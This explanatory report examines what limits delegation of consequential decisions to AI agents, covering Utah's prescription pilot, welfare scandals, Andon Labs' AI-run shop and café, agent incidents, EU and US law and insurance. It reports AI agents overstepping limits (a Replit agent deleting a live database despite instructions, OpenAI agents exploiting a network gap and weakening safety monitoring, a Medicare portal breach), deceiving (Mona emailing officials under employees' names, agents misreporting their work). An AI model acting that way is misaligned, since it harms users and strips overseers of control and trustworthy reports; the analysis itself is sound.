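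The state therefore chose to encourage patients to share their records without requiring it, and to be stricter about dangerous drugs. It removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and the painkiller ingredient butalbital from the list. For blood thinners such as apixaban, the memorandum proposed questions about bleeding before every renewal and a doctor's visit after about 90 days. So even among prescription renewals, the state's limits on AI depend on the drug.

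ABC News reported that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor, although the state says that several medical professionals reviewed the plan. After three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page for the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents, and no disagreement between doctors and the AI that Doctronic rated above minor-to-moderate risk. The page also said that outside testers had found possible weaknesses to deliberate attempts to trick the system.

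The state refused to suspend the pilot mainly because a doctor checks every renewal. That answers the concern about patients in phase one, but the purpose of the pilot is to find out when to stop checking every renewal in advance. Green warned more generally that the promise of human review can lead people to accept systems they would otherwise question.

### Who had the right to decide, and who answers

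The legitimacy objections would have remained even if the AI had made no mistakes. The board learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Its chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, told ABC News that officials had in effect said the board had no say. The state points out that the board's role is advisory.

Liability was unclear too. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Doctronic had bought malpractice insurance that held the AI to the same standard as a doctor. Yet the state found that the company's terms of service included a clause saying the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and a cap on damages of $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The memorandum called for the state to strike the clause and lift the cap for renewals in the pilot. Participating companies may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and they must carry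 insurance or set aside their own money to cover it.

A licensed doctor's name appears on every renewal, even if the doctor didn't make the decision, which patients might not realize. Under the original agreement, the state promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber of renewals that the AI handled, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue.

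Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, raised the same problem in the medical journal commentary *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to TechTarget, she found the contract unclear about who is accountable if the AI's errors injure patients. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor substantially changes an accepted product without the scrutiny it faced at the start. This is a serious worry statistically, because if Doctronic changes its model after 250 clean cases, those cases are evidence about the old model.

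### How the programme widened

On 5 October 2026, Utah announced three more pilots (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). One renews prescriptions, one plans pelvic floor therapy, and the third, from Nolla Health, issues first-time prescriptions for acne treatments. Doctronic's AI had no authority to start a patient on a drug, so Nolla's pilot gives AI a new kind of decision.

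HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors in the pilot check the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then at least 10% each month. Even if the first 100 patients' prescriptions contain no serious errors, the rate of serious errors could still be up to 3%. Under the cost model, that rate would be acceptable if errors do little damage, and the pilot covers only eight creams and gels whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling.

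Nolla also has two pass marks. Its prescriptions must match the reviewing doctors' decisions at least 95% of the time, and it must miss no "hard stops". These are cases in which the patient doesn't qualify for the drug and must go straight to a doctor. Doctronic's 91% would have failed the first test, but its 97% after a second opinion would have passed. How much the second test shows depends on how many hard-stop cases turn up. If only ten of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop, catching all ten shows only that the AI misses fewer than about 26% of such cases.

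This time the company met the medical board before the state approved the pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, still objected that AI tools shouldn't practise medicine on their own. In July, Public Citizen had published a letter from 11 organisations asking the Federation of State Medical Boards to urge state boards to oppose AI renewals until the legality and safety of those renewals had been reviewed further.

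Utah offers some support for the view that oversight and legitimacy limit delegation more than capability does. The office extended phase one by asking for more evidence, and it added new pilots after giving the board a role and clarifying liability. But the case doesn't separate the effect of oversight from that of capability, because the new pilots use different AI systems for different tasks, and officials may have wanted more cases from Doctronic partly because they doubted that 91% was good enough.

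### A deadline instead of a pass mark

In April 2026, the United Arab Emirates set a target of running half of its federal government's services and operations on AI agents within two years. The target doesn't specify the standard an agent must meet first. Utah's agreement instead makes any increase in the AI's authority depend on how many cases have been reviewed, and sets no deadline.

We can learn little about consequential decisions from the percentage alone. Suppose a ministry runs ten services, and agents answer questions, book appointments and check forms in five of them. It has reached 50%, although officials may still decide every permit application. Another ministry could reach 50% by letting agents refuse residence permits without review. We could compare the two only if the government published which decisions take effect without a person's approval, how often people appeal, and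 how many appeals succeed.

A deadline also makes a rise in delegation harder to interpret. A government may reach its target on time because the agents were good enough, because the controls were good enough, or because officials had orders to meet it.

### Governments that delegated to much simpler systems

Two scandals from before AI agents existed show that a government can hand over serious decisions without a capable system or adequate safeguards. Both involved welfare payments to people who had little money to cover a mistake.

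From 2015 to 2019, Australia's government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to claim back benefits. Entitlement depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed income for the whole year. The scheme often divided the yearly figure by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. Someone who was unemployed for six months and then earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the next six would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight all year, and so to have hidden income while on benefits. The government would then demand repayment of money the person had been entitled to.

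Officials had previously investigated such mismatches themselves. Under the new scheme, recipients had to prove the debt wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before. The number of reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. In 2021, a federal judge approving a settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed about 1.76 billion dollars from some 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that this use of averages would be unlawful.

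Anyone who knew that casual workers' incomes vary could have seen the error. The government went ahead because it expected large savings. In terms of the cost model, it treated L as small because other people bore the cost of its mistakes. Neither capability nor oversight limited delegation here, since the government delegated the decisions without either.

Such scandals are a biased sample, because governments never hold royal commissions into simple automated systems that pay benefits correctly for 20 years. They show that governments can delegate recklessly, but not how often this happens.

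Unlike Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a process that included officials. From 2013, the tax authority used a risk model to score applications for childcare benefit and sent those with the highest scores to an official for review. The model treated not having Dutch citizenship as a sign of higher risk. Officials didn't see why an application had scored highly, so even without automation bias they had little basis for questioning the score.

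The tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraud over more than a decade, starting before the model existed, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Under the authority's reading of the law at the time, a family could have to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. A more accurate model would have picked out fewer innocent families for review, but it would not have helped a family that had in fact forgotten a signature.

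## What business trials and incidents show

Utah's regulators and the welfare agencies each delegated one kind of decision. Since 2025, the AI safety company Andon Labs has let agents try running a shop with real money, a job that involves dozens of kinds of decisions, from choosing stock to dismissing an employee who keeps arriving late.

### A vending business in an office

The first trial took place in Anthropic's San Francisco office in spring 2025 and lasted about a month. A version of Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, sold snacks from a small refrigerator. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and acted as the wholesaler.

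Claudius lost money, most steeply after an employee's joking request for a tungsten cube made such cubes popular. Claudius bought many metal cubes and sold them below cost. It passed up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells for $15 online, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

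By the time Anthropic published a second report, *Project Vend*, in December 2025, losing weeks had become rare and the business had expanded to New York and London. Claudius still could not pay suppliers, so a person had to approve every purchase.

It also still made mistakes that a human shopkeeper probably wouldn't. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which US law has banned since 1958. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to hire an employee as a guard for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. A staff member stepped in each time. Wall Street Journal reporters, who tested the system in their own newsroom, talked it into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

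### Where the improvement came from

Anthropic replaced the model between the two rounds, first with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then with 4.5. It also changed the instructions, tools and procedures, so the better results can't be credited to the model alone.

Some of the gains came fairly clearly from new tools and procedures. Claudius had been selling goods below cost, and the new inventory system always showed what each item had cost. A new payment-link tool let it collect the money before it ordered anything. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, which made prices higher and waits longer, but more realistic.

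Only some of these changes are safeguards. Payment in advance limits the loss from a bad customer, but the inventory system makes the same model more capable without closer supervision.

Supervision by another AI helped much less. Anthropic gave Claudius a "CEO", a second agent that had to approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the CEO agent granted about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop the entire sale. Both agents used the same model and had many of the same blind spots. Anthropic suspects the business may have started making money despite the CEO agent.

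The customers, Anthropic's employees, had also grown tired of pestering Claudius for discounts, which alone would have improved the accounts. To isolate the effect of the model, Anthropic could have run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old tools, for similar customers.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened. It attributes this to poor long-term planning, poor judgement and a habit of pleasing customers at the expense of profit. The last is closer to an alignment problem than a capability problem, since an agent can know that a discount loses money and grant it anyway.

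### A shop in San Francisco

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to physical shops with employees. According to Fortune (2026), a lead agent directs others that handle purchasing, logistics and customer messages, and there are no human "decision-makers".

The first, Andon Market, opened in San Francisco in April. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna was built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It planned and stocked the shop but did not schedule any staff for opening day, SFist (2026) reported. It also found decorators online, gave them instructions by phone and paid them, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which summarises a Bloomberg article. Luna estimated that the shop needed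 to take in about $500 a day to break even.

By September, $60,000 of the $100,000 was left. Five months' rent would come to $37,500, which would explain most of the $40,000 loss if the rent comes out of Luna's budget. An SFGate reporter quoted by Slashdot found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and thought the stock was useless.

It is hard to establish how much authority the AI agent Luna has. *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Luna's name, lists orders for tinned seafood and changes to staff schedules as decisions that no human approved first. An SFGate reporter wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp every decision. A shop assistant told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he ran the store and the AI had a checklist. His account probably deserves more weight than the agent's, because agents often misreport their own work.

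In August, Luna, an AI store manager, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The decision seems reasonable, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had to be reminded of the lateness policy it had written. Andon Labs legally employs all the staff and its own people handle personnel matters, so an employee's pay never depends on Luna alone.

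### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in mid-April with a budget of about $21,000, run by an agent called Mona that was built on Google's Gemini. In its first weeks, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, much of it on setup, according to Landymore (2026) in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*.

Mona hired baristas, opened accounts with wholesalers and got a permit for outdoor seating. It was worse at the daily routine. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, according to an Andon Labs account quoted by Willison (2026).

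Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's context window, which limits how much text it can process at once. When an old order dropped out of the window, Mona could no longer take it into account. A larger window would make this mistake less common, and so would giving the same model an automatic list of past orders.

Some obstacles lay outside the model and its tools. Many Swedish companies and authorities identify people through BankID, a digital identity that Mona couldn't get. Mona therefore chose suppliers that didn't ask for it, and signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices, according to tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI*. It had to ask a person for help to register the business and file its taxes.

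Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café was still struggling in November. It made fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Removing the remaining human supervision would not make such a café profitable.

None of these results includes a comparison with human managers. Many new cafés lose money in their first months under human managers, and Andon Labs did not open a similar café with a person in charge. It also didn't expect its San Francisco shop to make much money, because it runs these businesses to find out where agents fail. Its willingness to give an agent a credit card is therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary retailer would risk. Evidence from more ordinary businesses may come soon, since Andon Labs opened a waiting list in September for Pion,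 a version of its platform that lets anyone hand a company over to agents.

### Incidents in which agents had real authority

Bad stock decisions cost Andon Labs a few thousand dollars. Agents have done more serious things, some at companies that weren't running an experiment.

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Although he had told it to make no further changes, the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then reported that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin was able to restore it. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating customers' test databases from their live ones.

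Mona's worst behaviour at the café did no lasting damage. While applying for an alcohol licence, it emailed officials under the names of Andon Labs' employees because it had concluded that officials would take real people more seriously. It promised to stop when staff objected, but soon sent another message under a different employee's name. Sábado's *Café experimental sueco tem baristas humanos* reports that an earlier agent, in a simulated vending business, had promised customers refunds it never paid and misled suppliers about competitors' prices.

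OpenAI has published the longest list of such cases. By 16 October 2026 it had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Four days later it described two more, in which agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. In one of the best-documented incidents, an agent found a gap in its network restrictions, which led OpenAI to pause training in September.

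In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The largest loss came in late October 2026, when thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record. Binance's investigation found that the thieves had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool that belonged to the exchange. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the hijacked tool was the only new element, because every other step could have been done without AI.

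### Better models or better safeguards

For each case, the table covers whether a more capable model would have avoided the problem and whether a safeguard would have prevented it. It includes Mona's gloves as an example of an ordinary mistake.

| Case | Would a more capable model have avoided this? | Would a narrower permission, an approval step or a way to undo the action have prevented it? | Alignment at fault? |
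|---|---|---|---|
| Café's 3,000 gloves | Probably. A model that remembered its past orders would have had less reason to reorder | Yes. A cap on quantities would have been enough | No |
| Café's emails under false names | Probably not. Mona used the names deliberately, to be more persuasive | Yes. The email system could have allowed only Mona's own name | Yes |
| Replit's deletion | Perhaps. Newer models break explicit rules less often, but this agent already had a clear instruction | Yes. An agent without write access to live data can't delete it. The undo limited the harm | Yes |
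| OpenAI's network gap | No. Finding the gap took skill | Yes. A closed network would have kept the agent in, and a working automatic stop would have ended the run sooner | Yes |
| Medicare portal | Probably not. A better model would be better at getting into such systems | Probably. Limits on which outside systems the agent could reach would have kept it away | Yes, if nobody had told it to enter |
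| Binance theft | Perhaps. A model that is harder to manipulate might have resisted | Perhaps. Narrower access would have made the tool less useful, but the thieves had other methods | No. Outsiders hijacked the tool |

The ability to undo the agent's actions would have done little in the last two cases, because nobody can make a patient's record private again once an outsider has read it, and cryptocurrency transfers are usually final. In the Medicare case, the three-month delay in telling the government was a failure of oversight, regardless of the agent's abilities.

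The approval steps are less reliable than they look. A barista asked to approve an order for 3,000 gloves would surely object, but most people in Anthropic's planted-error test let a dangerous command through. Restricted permissions don't depend on anyone's attention, which is why most of the answers in the third column rely on them.

More capability would not have helped much in the cases where alignment was at fault, and could have made some of them worse. A better writer than Mona might have sent officials false emails that nobody recognised as false. This is some evidence against the view that organisations need only wait for better models. It doesn't establish that safeguards are the binding limit on delegation, because of how these cases came to be known.

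### Why hindsight favours safeguards

After an accident, an investigator can almost always name a permission that would have prevented it if withheld, since an agent with no permissions can do no harm. The third column was therefore likely to contain mostly "yes" whatever the real causes were. A more useful test is whether the safeguard would have seemed worth its cost beforehand. Keeping an experimental agent away from a live database is an obvious precaution and costs little, whereas the café might spend more on having someone approve every napkin delivery than on the napkins.

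The question about capability is similarly flawed. A perfect model would not have ordered the gloves, but no such model is available, and it is hard to say what the next model would have done.

Incident reports also leave out the decisions that went well, so they aren't enough to calculate an error rate. Suppose a company discloses 19 serious errors by its agents in a year. That is about one in 1,000 if the agents made 20,000 consequential decisions and about one in a million if they made 20 million, but the list of incidents would look the same. A company that discloses no errors may have excellent agents, or it may not be monitoring them.

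Public incident databases have the same gap. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental economic organisation's incident monitor, records that Luna lied about its actions, surveilled employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. An incident monitor would not be expected to list the deliveries Luna tracked correctly or an employee's praise for its flexibility about time off.

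Every case in the table comes from an organisation that had already given an agent authority, so we can't tell from them why others held back. The owners' responses to failures are more informative. Replit and OpenAI both strengthened their controls and continued to delegate: Replit separated its databases and went on selling its agent, and OpenAI put its models back to work behind tighter containment. These responses may not be typical, because a company that quietly switched its agent off after a failure would rarely make the news.

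### What users report

A larger collection of failures comes from reports by ordinary users. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for accounts of agents that handled a task in ways the user hadn't expected or wanted. They found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 categories in seven groups.

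| Group | Example | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | Runs on long after it has stopped making progress | 29.0% |
| Adherence | Ignores an explicit instruction or an approved plan | 26.8% |
| Misrepresentation | Reports an action it never took | 17.3% |
| Limits of autonomy | Takes a drastic step without asking | 15.7% |
| Social norms | Sounds more certain than it should | 6.8% |
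| Exposure of information | Reveals another customer's data | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | Passes the check but misses the point | 1.9% |

Many of the complaints in the study concern how an agent used its authority. Users complained more often that agents acted without permission (4.2% of failures) than that agents asked when they should have gone ahead (1.2%). The study left out success stories and pure failures of capability, such as being unable to solve a coding problem, so these shares can't show whether capability is the main problem.

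The share of reports in the adherence group, which covers ignored instructions and abandoned plans, fell from about 31% to 21% over the 18 months, while the share about stopping and resources rose. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions and that users then gave them longer tasks, with more room to waste time and money. That would fit the improvement in rule-following that Rabanser and colleagues measured. But the adherence share could also have fallen without those failures becoming rarer, if other complaints grew faster.

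The researchers also asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of the failures. Users generally expected the kinds they rated most serious, such as bypassing a security control, to be the hardest to notice. If they are right, people supervising an agent will mostly catch the least serious failures. However, only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, and many had never seen the failure they were rating. Just five of 17 had known an agent to bypass a security control, which could mean that it rarely happens or usually goes unnoticed.

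Participants' memories were a poor guide to the failures they had experienced. Only 36 of the 73 participants could recall a specific failure of this kind before they read the descriptions. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery, 13 had experienced it, yet none of the 73 had mentioned it unprompted. How often a failure came up on Reddit was also unrelated to how many participants had experienced it. Executives who answer surveys about what holds agents back are probably relying on the same kind of memory.

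People who had experienced a failure rated such failures as less serious than other participants did, and were more willing to delegate again. They may have learned that the damage was easy to repair. But the study recruited frequent users, so anyone who had given up on agents after a bad experience was unlikely to take part.

Participants' most common long-term remedy was better instructions (36% of the remedies proposed). Those who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one relied more on instructions and on checking the work themselves. Instructions are quick to write and don't make the agent less useful, but Lemkin's agent deleted his database even after he had given it a clear instruction.

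## Where law and insurance require a human

Some decisions stay with people because a rule requires it, even if an agent could make them well. In Utah, for example, only licensed professionals could renew prescriptions until the state waived that rule for Doctronic. Most laws on consequential decisions are less strict and let a machine decide under certain conditions, usually including that a person can review the case.

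Suppose a woman asks her bank for a 15,000-euro loan to buy a car. The bank's AI agent gets her score from a credit agency, reads her bank statements and turns her down within seconds.

### The refusal under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such a refusal is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the applicant, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. Even then, she can give her side, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

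The bank can't always avoid the rule by having an employee make the final decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the EU, a woman who had been refused a loan asked the German credit agency SCHUFA about the data behind her score. SCHUFA gave her the score but kept the weighting secret, and argued that its customers made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The Court of Justice ruled that if a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise the applicant couldn't get an explanation from anyone, because the agency wouldn't count as having made a decision and the bank wouldn't know how the score was calculated. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked at who had real authority over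 the loan rather than who had formal authority.

Article 22 still applies unchanged in December 2026, but the EU is negotiating a reform. The campaign group EDRi (2026) warned that the European Commission's proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. A compromise text described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) kept the prohibition and clarified that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks must wait until the European Parliament agrees its own.

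The clarification would matter to lenders because a bank that employs many loan officers may struggle to argue that it needs a machine to decide. If the clarification becomes law and banks then automate more refusals with the models they already have, that would be good evidence that the law had been stopping them.

### What the AI Act will add

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but it doesn't require a person to approve each loan refusal.

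Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the developer must build in oversight measures or specify them for the bank, but the bank has no clear duty to carry them out. The bank must, however, assign oversight to competent people with training and authority, and suspend the system when certain risks appear. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that it will always be possible to stop or reverse an agent, since irreversible actions may leave no safe state to return to.

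None of these duties applies to the bank yet. According to Cooley's *digital ai omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026), an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the group of uses that includes credit. The date for AI in products such as machinery is August 2028. Article 14 therefore can't have required any bank to keep a person in charge of loans in 2026, though some may be preparing for it.

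### The same refusal in the United States

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines a consequential decision as one about a consumer's access to, or the terms of, education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. This clearly covers the refused loan, but not a 400,000-euro payment to a new supplier, because that isn't a decision about a consumer, however hard it is to reverse. Article 22 also protects individuals, so neither law is the reason companies keep people in charge of large payments to each other.

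Colorado's law applies whenever a system "materially influences" a decision, so involving an employee doesn't exempt the bank. Within 30 days of the refusal, the bank must explain in plain language what it decided and what part the system played. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review", but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Rules adopted on 19 November direct companies to consider the potential harm to the consumer, the cost of review, its technical feasibility and whether qualified staff are available. A company that refuses a review must support its refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

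Colorado's new AI law is weaker than the one it replaces. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) notes that the state dropped a duty of reasonable care to prevent discrimination and a requirement for annual impact assessments. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new act, and a federal court order temporarily bars him from doing so. The state also considers its own agencies and local governments exempt, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), so the act wouldn't have stopped a government scheme like Australia's Robodebt.

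Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day but have very different thresholds. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A company can stay outside them by using a reviewer who understands the output, weighs other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Many bank loans fall outside California's rules because a federal financial privacy law covers the data.

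Federal policy would apply only if the applicant had asked a federal agency for the money, such as a disaster loan. The White House budget office's April 2025 memorandum on agencies' use of AI, M-25-21, classes a use as high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies had a year to start testing these systems before use, monitoring them continuously, training their operators, providing suitable human oversight, and offering people a timely human review and an appeal where appropriate. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements.

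### When a signature counts

Courts and lawmakers have tried to rule out human approval that is only a formality. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had dismissed drivers by automated decision. Employees had been involved, but the court found their role little more than symbolic. Colorado's act requires a reviewer who is trained for the job, has the authority to change the outcome, looks at the primary evidence, knows the main factors behind the output, and "does not default to the system output".

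By this standard, a loan officer who sees only a score and confirms 300 refusals a day is not reviewing them. An officer who opens the applicant's bank statements, notices that the agent mistook a single hospital bill for a monthly expense, and grants the loan is clearly reviewing the decision. It is harder to judge an officer who reads every file carefully and agrees with the agent 99% of the time, because the agent may be right that often or the officer may have stopped thinking independently. The bank could find out by planting wrong refusals among the real ones and checking whether the officer catches them.

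Article 22, Article 14 and Colorado's act specify the reviewer's position, training and information, but they don't set a minimum share of errors that the reviewer must catch. In experiments, people who met such requirements still missed many errors. A bank could therefore comply in good faith and still have a review that changes very little.

### Who pays for the agent's mistakes

An organisation that deploys an agent is generally responsible for what the agent does. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal applied this principle to Air Canada, whose chatbot had given a grieving customer wrong information about a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about 800 Canadian dollars.

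Financial regulators in the UK and Australia expect companies to name a person who is accountable for what AI does, according to Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio. He told Help Net Security that "the vendor is never the answer" when an agent does damage. He is broadly right that the deployer is accountable, but the vendor can be liable too. Under Colorado's act, if a bank uses a credit system as its developer intended and the system discriminates unlawfully, the court divides the fault between the bank and the developer. The act also voids contract terms that would make either of them cover liability for the other's discrimination.

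Liability alone doesn't explain why a company would hold back an agent that makes fewer mistakes than its staff, because employers are usually liable for their employees' mistakes too. In the earlier invoice example, errors cost an average of $100 per invoice with the clerk and $20 with the more accurate agent, so a company that pays for every error should prefer the agent.

Insurance can reverse that preference. Suppose the company's policy covers 90% of the losses from employees' errors but excludes those caused by AI. The company then pays $10 per invoice for the clerk's errors and the full $20 for the agent's. Unless the insurer lowers the premium, the company saves money by keeping the clerk, even though the clerk makes five times as many mistakes.

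### What insurers exclude and cover

Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses in January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans at the time to use them.

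Insurers mainly fear many losses with the same cause. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could pay $400 or $500 million for one company's faulty agent, but not for a developer's mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once. If an insurer's customers all use the same model, insuring more of them may only increase the possible loss.

Other insurers have begun to sell cover for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that pays out if a system performs much worse than it did at the start, for example if its accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded the same year, audits agents against a standard before insuring them.

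An insurer has to measure an agent's error rate to set a price, and many deployers haven't measured it. Insurance could therefore increase delegation even if agents don't improve, by showing which ones are already good enough and spreading the cost of rare losses. But exclusions and new policies don't show how many companies have kept a person in charge because they couldn't get cover.

### Whether the rules are really about capability

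If a rule requires a person only because machines make too many mistakes, better models would remove the reason for it. The table separates the requirements that better models could meet from those they couldn't.

| Requirement | Could a better model meet it? |
|---|---|
| Few errors and no unlawful discrimination | Largely |
| Understandable reasons for the refusal | Partly. The model has to give the true reasons, and the bank has to pass them on |
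| Correction of wrong data | Partly. A better model may notice contradictions, but often only the applicant knows that a record is wrong |
| A person who reconsiders the refusal | No |
| Someone who answers for the harm | No |

The GDPR's preamble calls for sound statistical methods and measures to minimise errors, so capability was part of the concern behind it. But Article 22 makes no exception for accuracy, so even an agent that never wrongly refused a loan would need one of the article's three exceptions. The AI Act requires both accuracy and human oversight, so an accurate system still needs oversight. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the technical standards describe how to measure accuracy but don't set a minimum level.

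Giving reasons and allowing appeals also helps to find errors. The woman in the SCHUFA case said that some of the agency's data about her was wrong, which she could hardly prove without knowing what had gone into her score. If nobody can challenge refusals, a bank may never learn how many of the people it turned away would have repaid. Appeals are therefore partly a way to measure capability, though people may want the right to appeal even if the machine is perfect.

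These rules mostly don't reflect limits in AI capability, and they leave more room for delegation than their wording suggests. Under Article 22's exceptions and Colorado's act, an agent can refuse a loan by itself as long as a person is available afterwards. Recent changes in the law had little to do with how well AI performs. Gardhouse and colleagues say late technical standards were a key reason for postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties.

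### What a required human can cost

Results from Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that mandatory review can do harm where a machine decides better than the person checking it. In medicine, patients could die as a result. Review can also be expensive, and Gardhouse and colleagues accept that it may undermine an agent's main selling point, its ability to work alone.

Businesses have made the same complaint in Colorado. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) called some of the draft requirements infeasible and objected that the state had published no quantitative estimate of their cost. The Chamber represents the companies that would have to pay, but the state does need such an estimate to judge whether review is worth it.

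Human review can add errors, depending on which cases reach the reviewer. Suppose an agent refuses 10,000 loans, 500 of them wrongly. A loan officer reviews them all, corrects 40% of the wrong refusals and mistakenly overturns 4% of the right ones. She fixes 200 errors but makes 380 new ones, so the total rises from 500 to 680. At these rates, her review reduces errors only if more than about 9% of the refusals she sees are wrong.

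Review on request can pass that test even when reviewing everything fails it. Suppose half of the wrongly refused applicants ask for a review, but only a tenth of the others do. The officer then sees 1,200 cases, about 21% of them wrong. She fixes 100 errors and makes 38, so the total number of errors falls from 500 to 438, with about an eighth of the work of reviewing everything. Wrongly granting a loan may cost more or less than wrongly refusing one, which would shift the break-even point. The result also depends on people knowing that they can appeal. In this example, 250 of the 500 wrongly refused applicants never ask, so the officer never sees their files.

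## What experts say and on what grounds

Most experts who speak publicly about AI agents say whether organisations should let them make consequential decisions, but few try to explain why organisations don't. A scientist may be right that agents are too unreliable to approve loans, even if banks hold back for legal reasons. Expert statements are therefore better evidence of the risks of delegating than of what actually stops organisations from doing it.

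### Reliability where errors are costly

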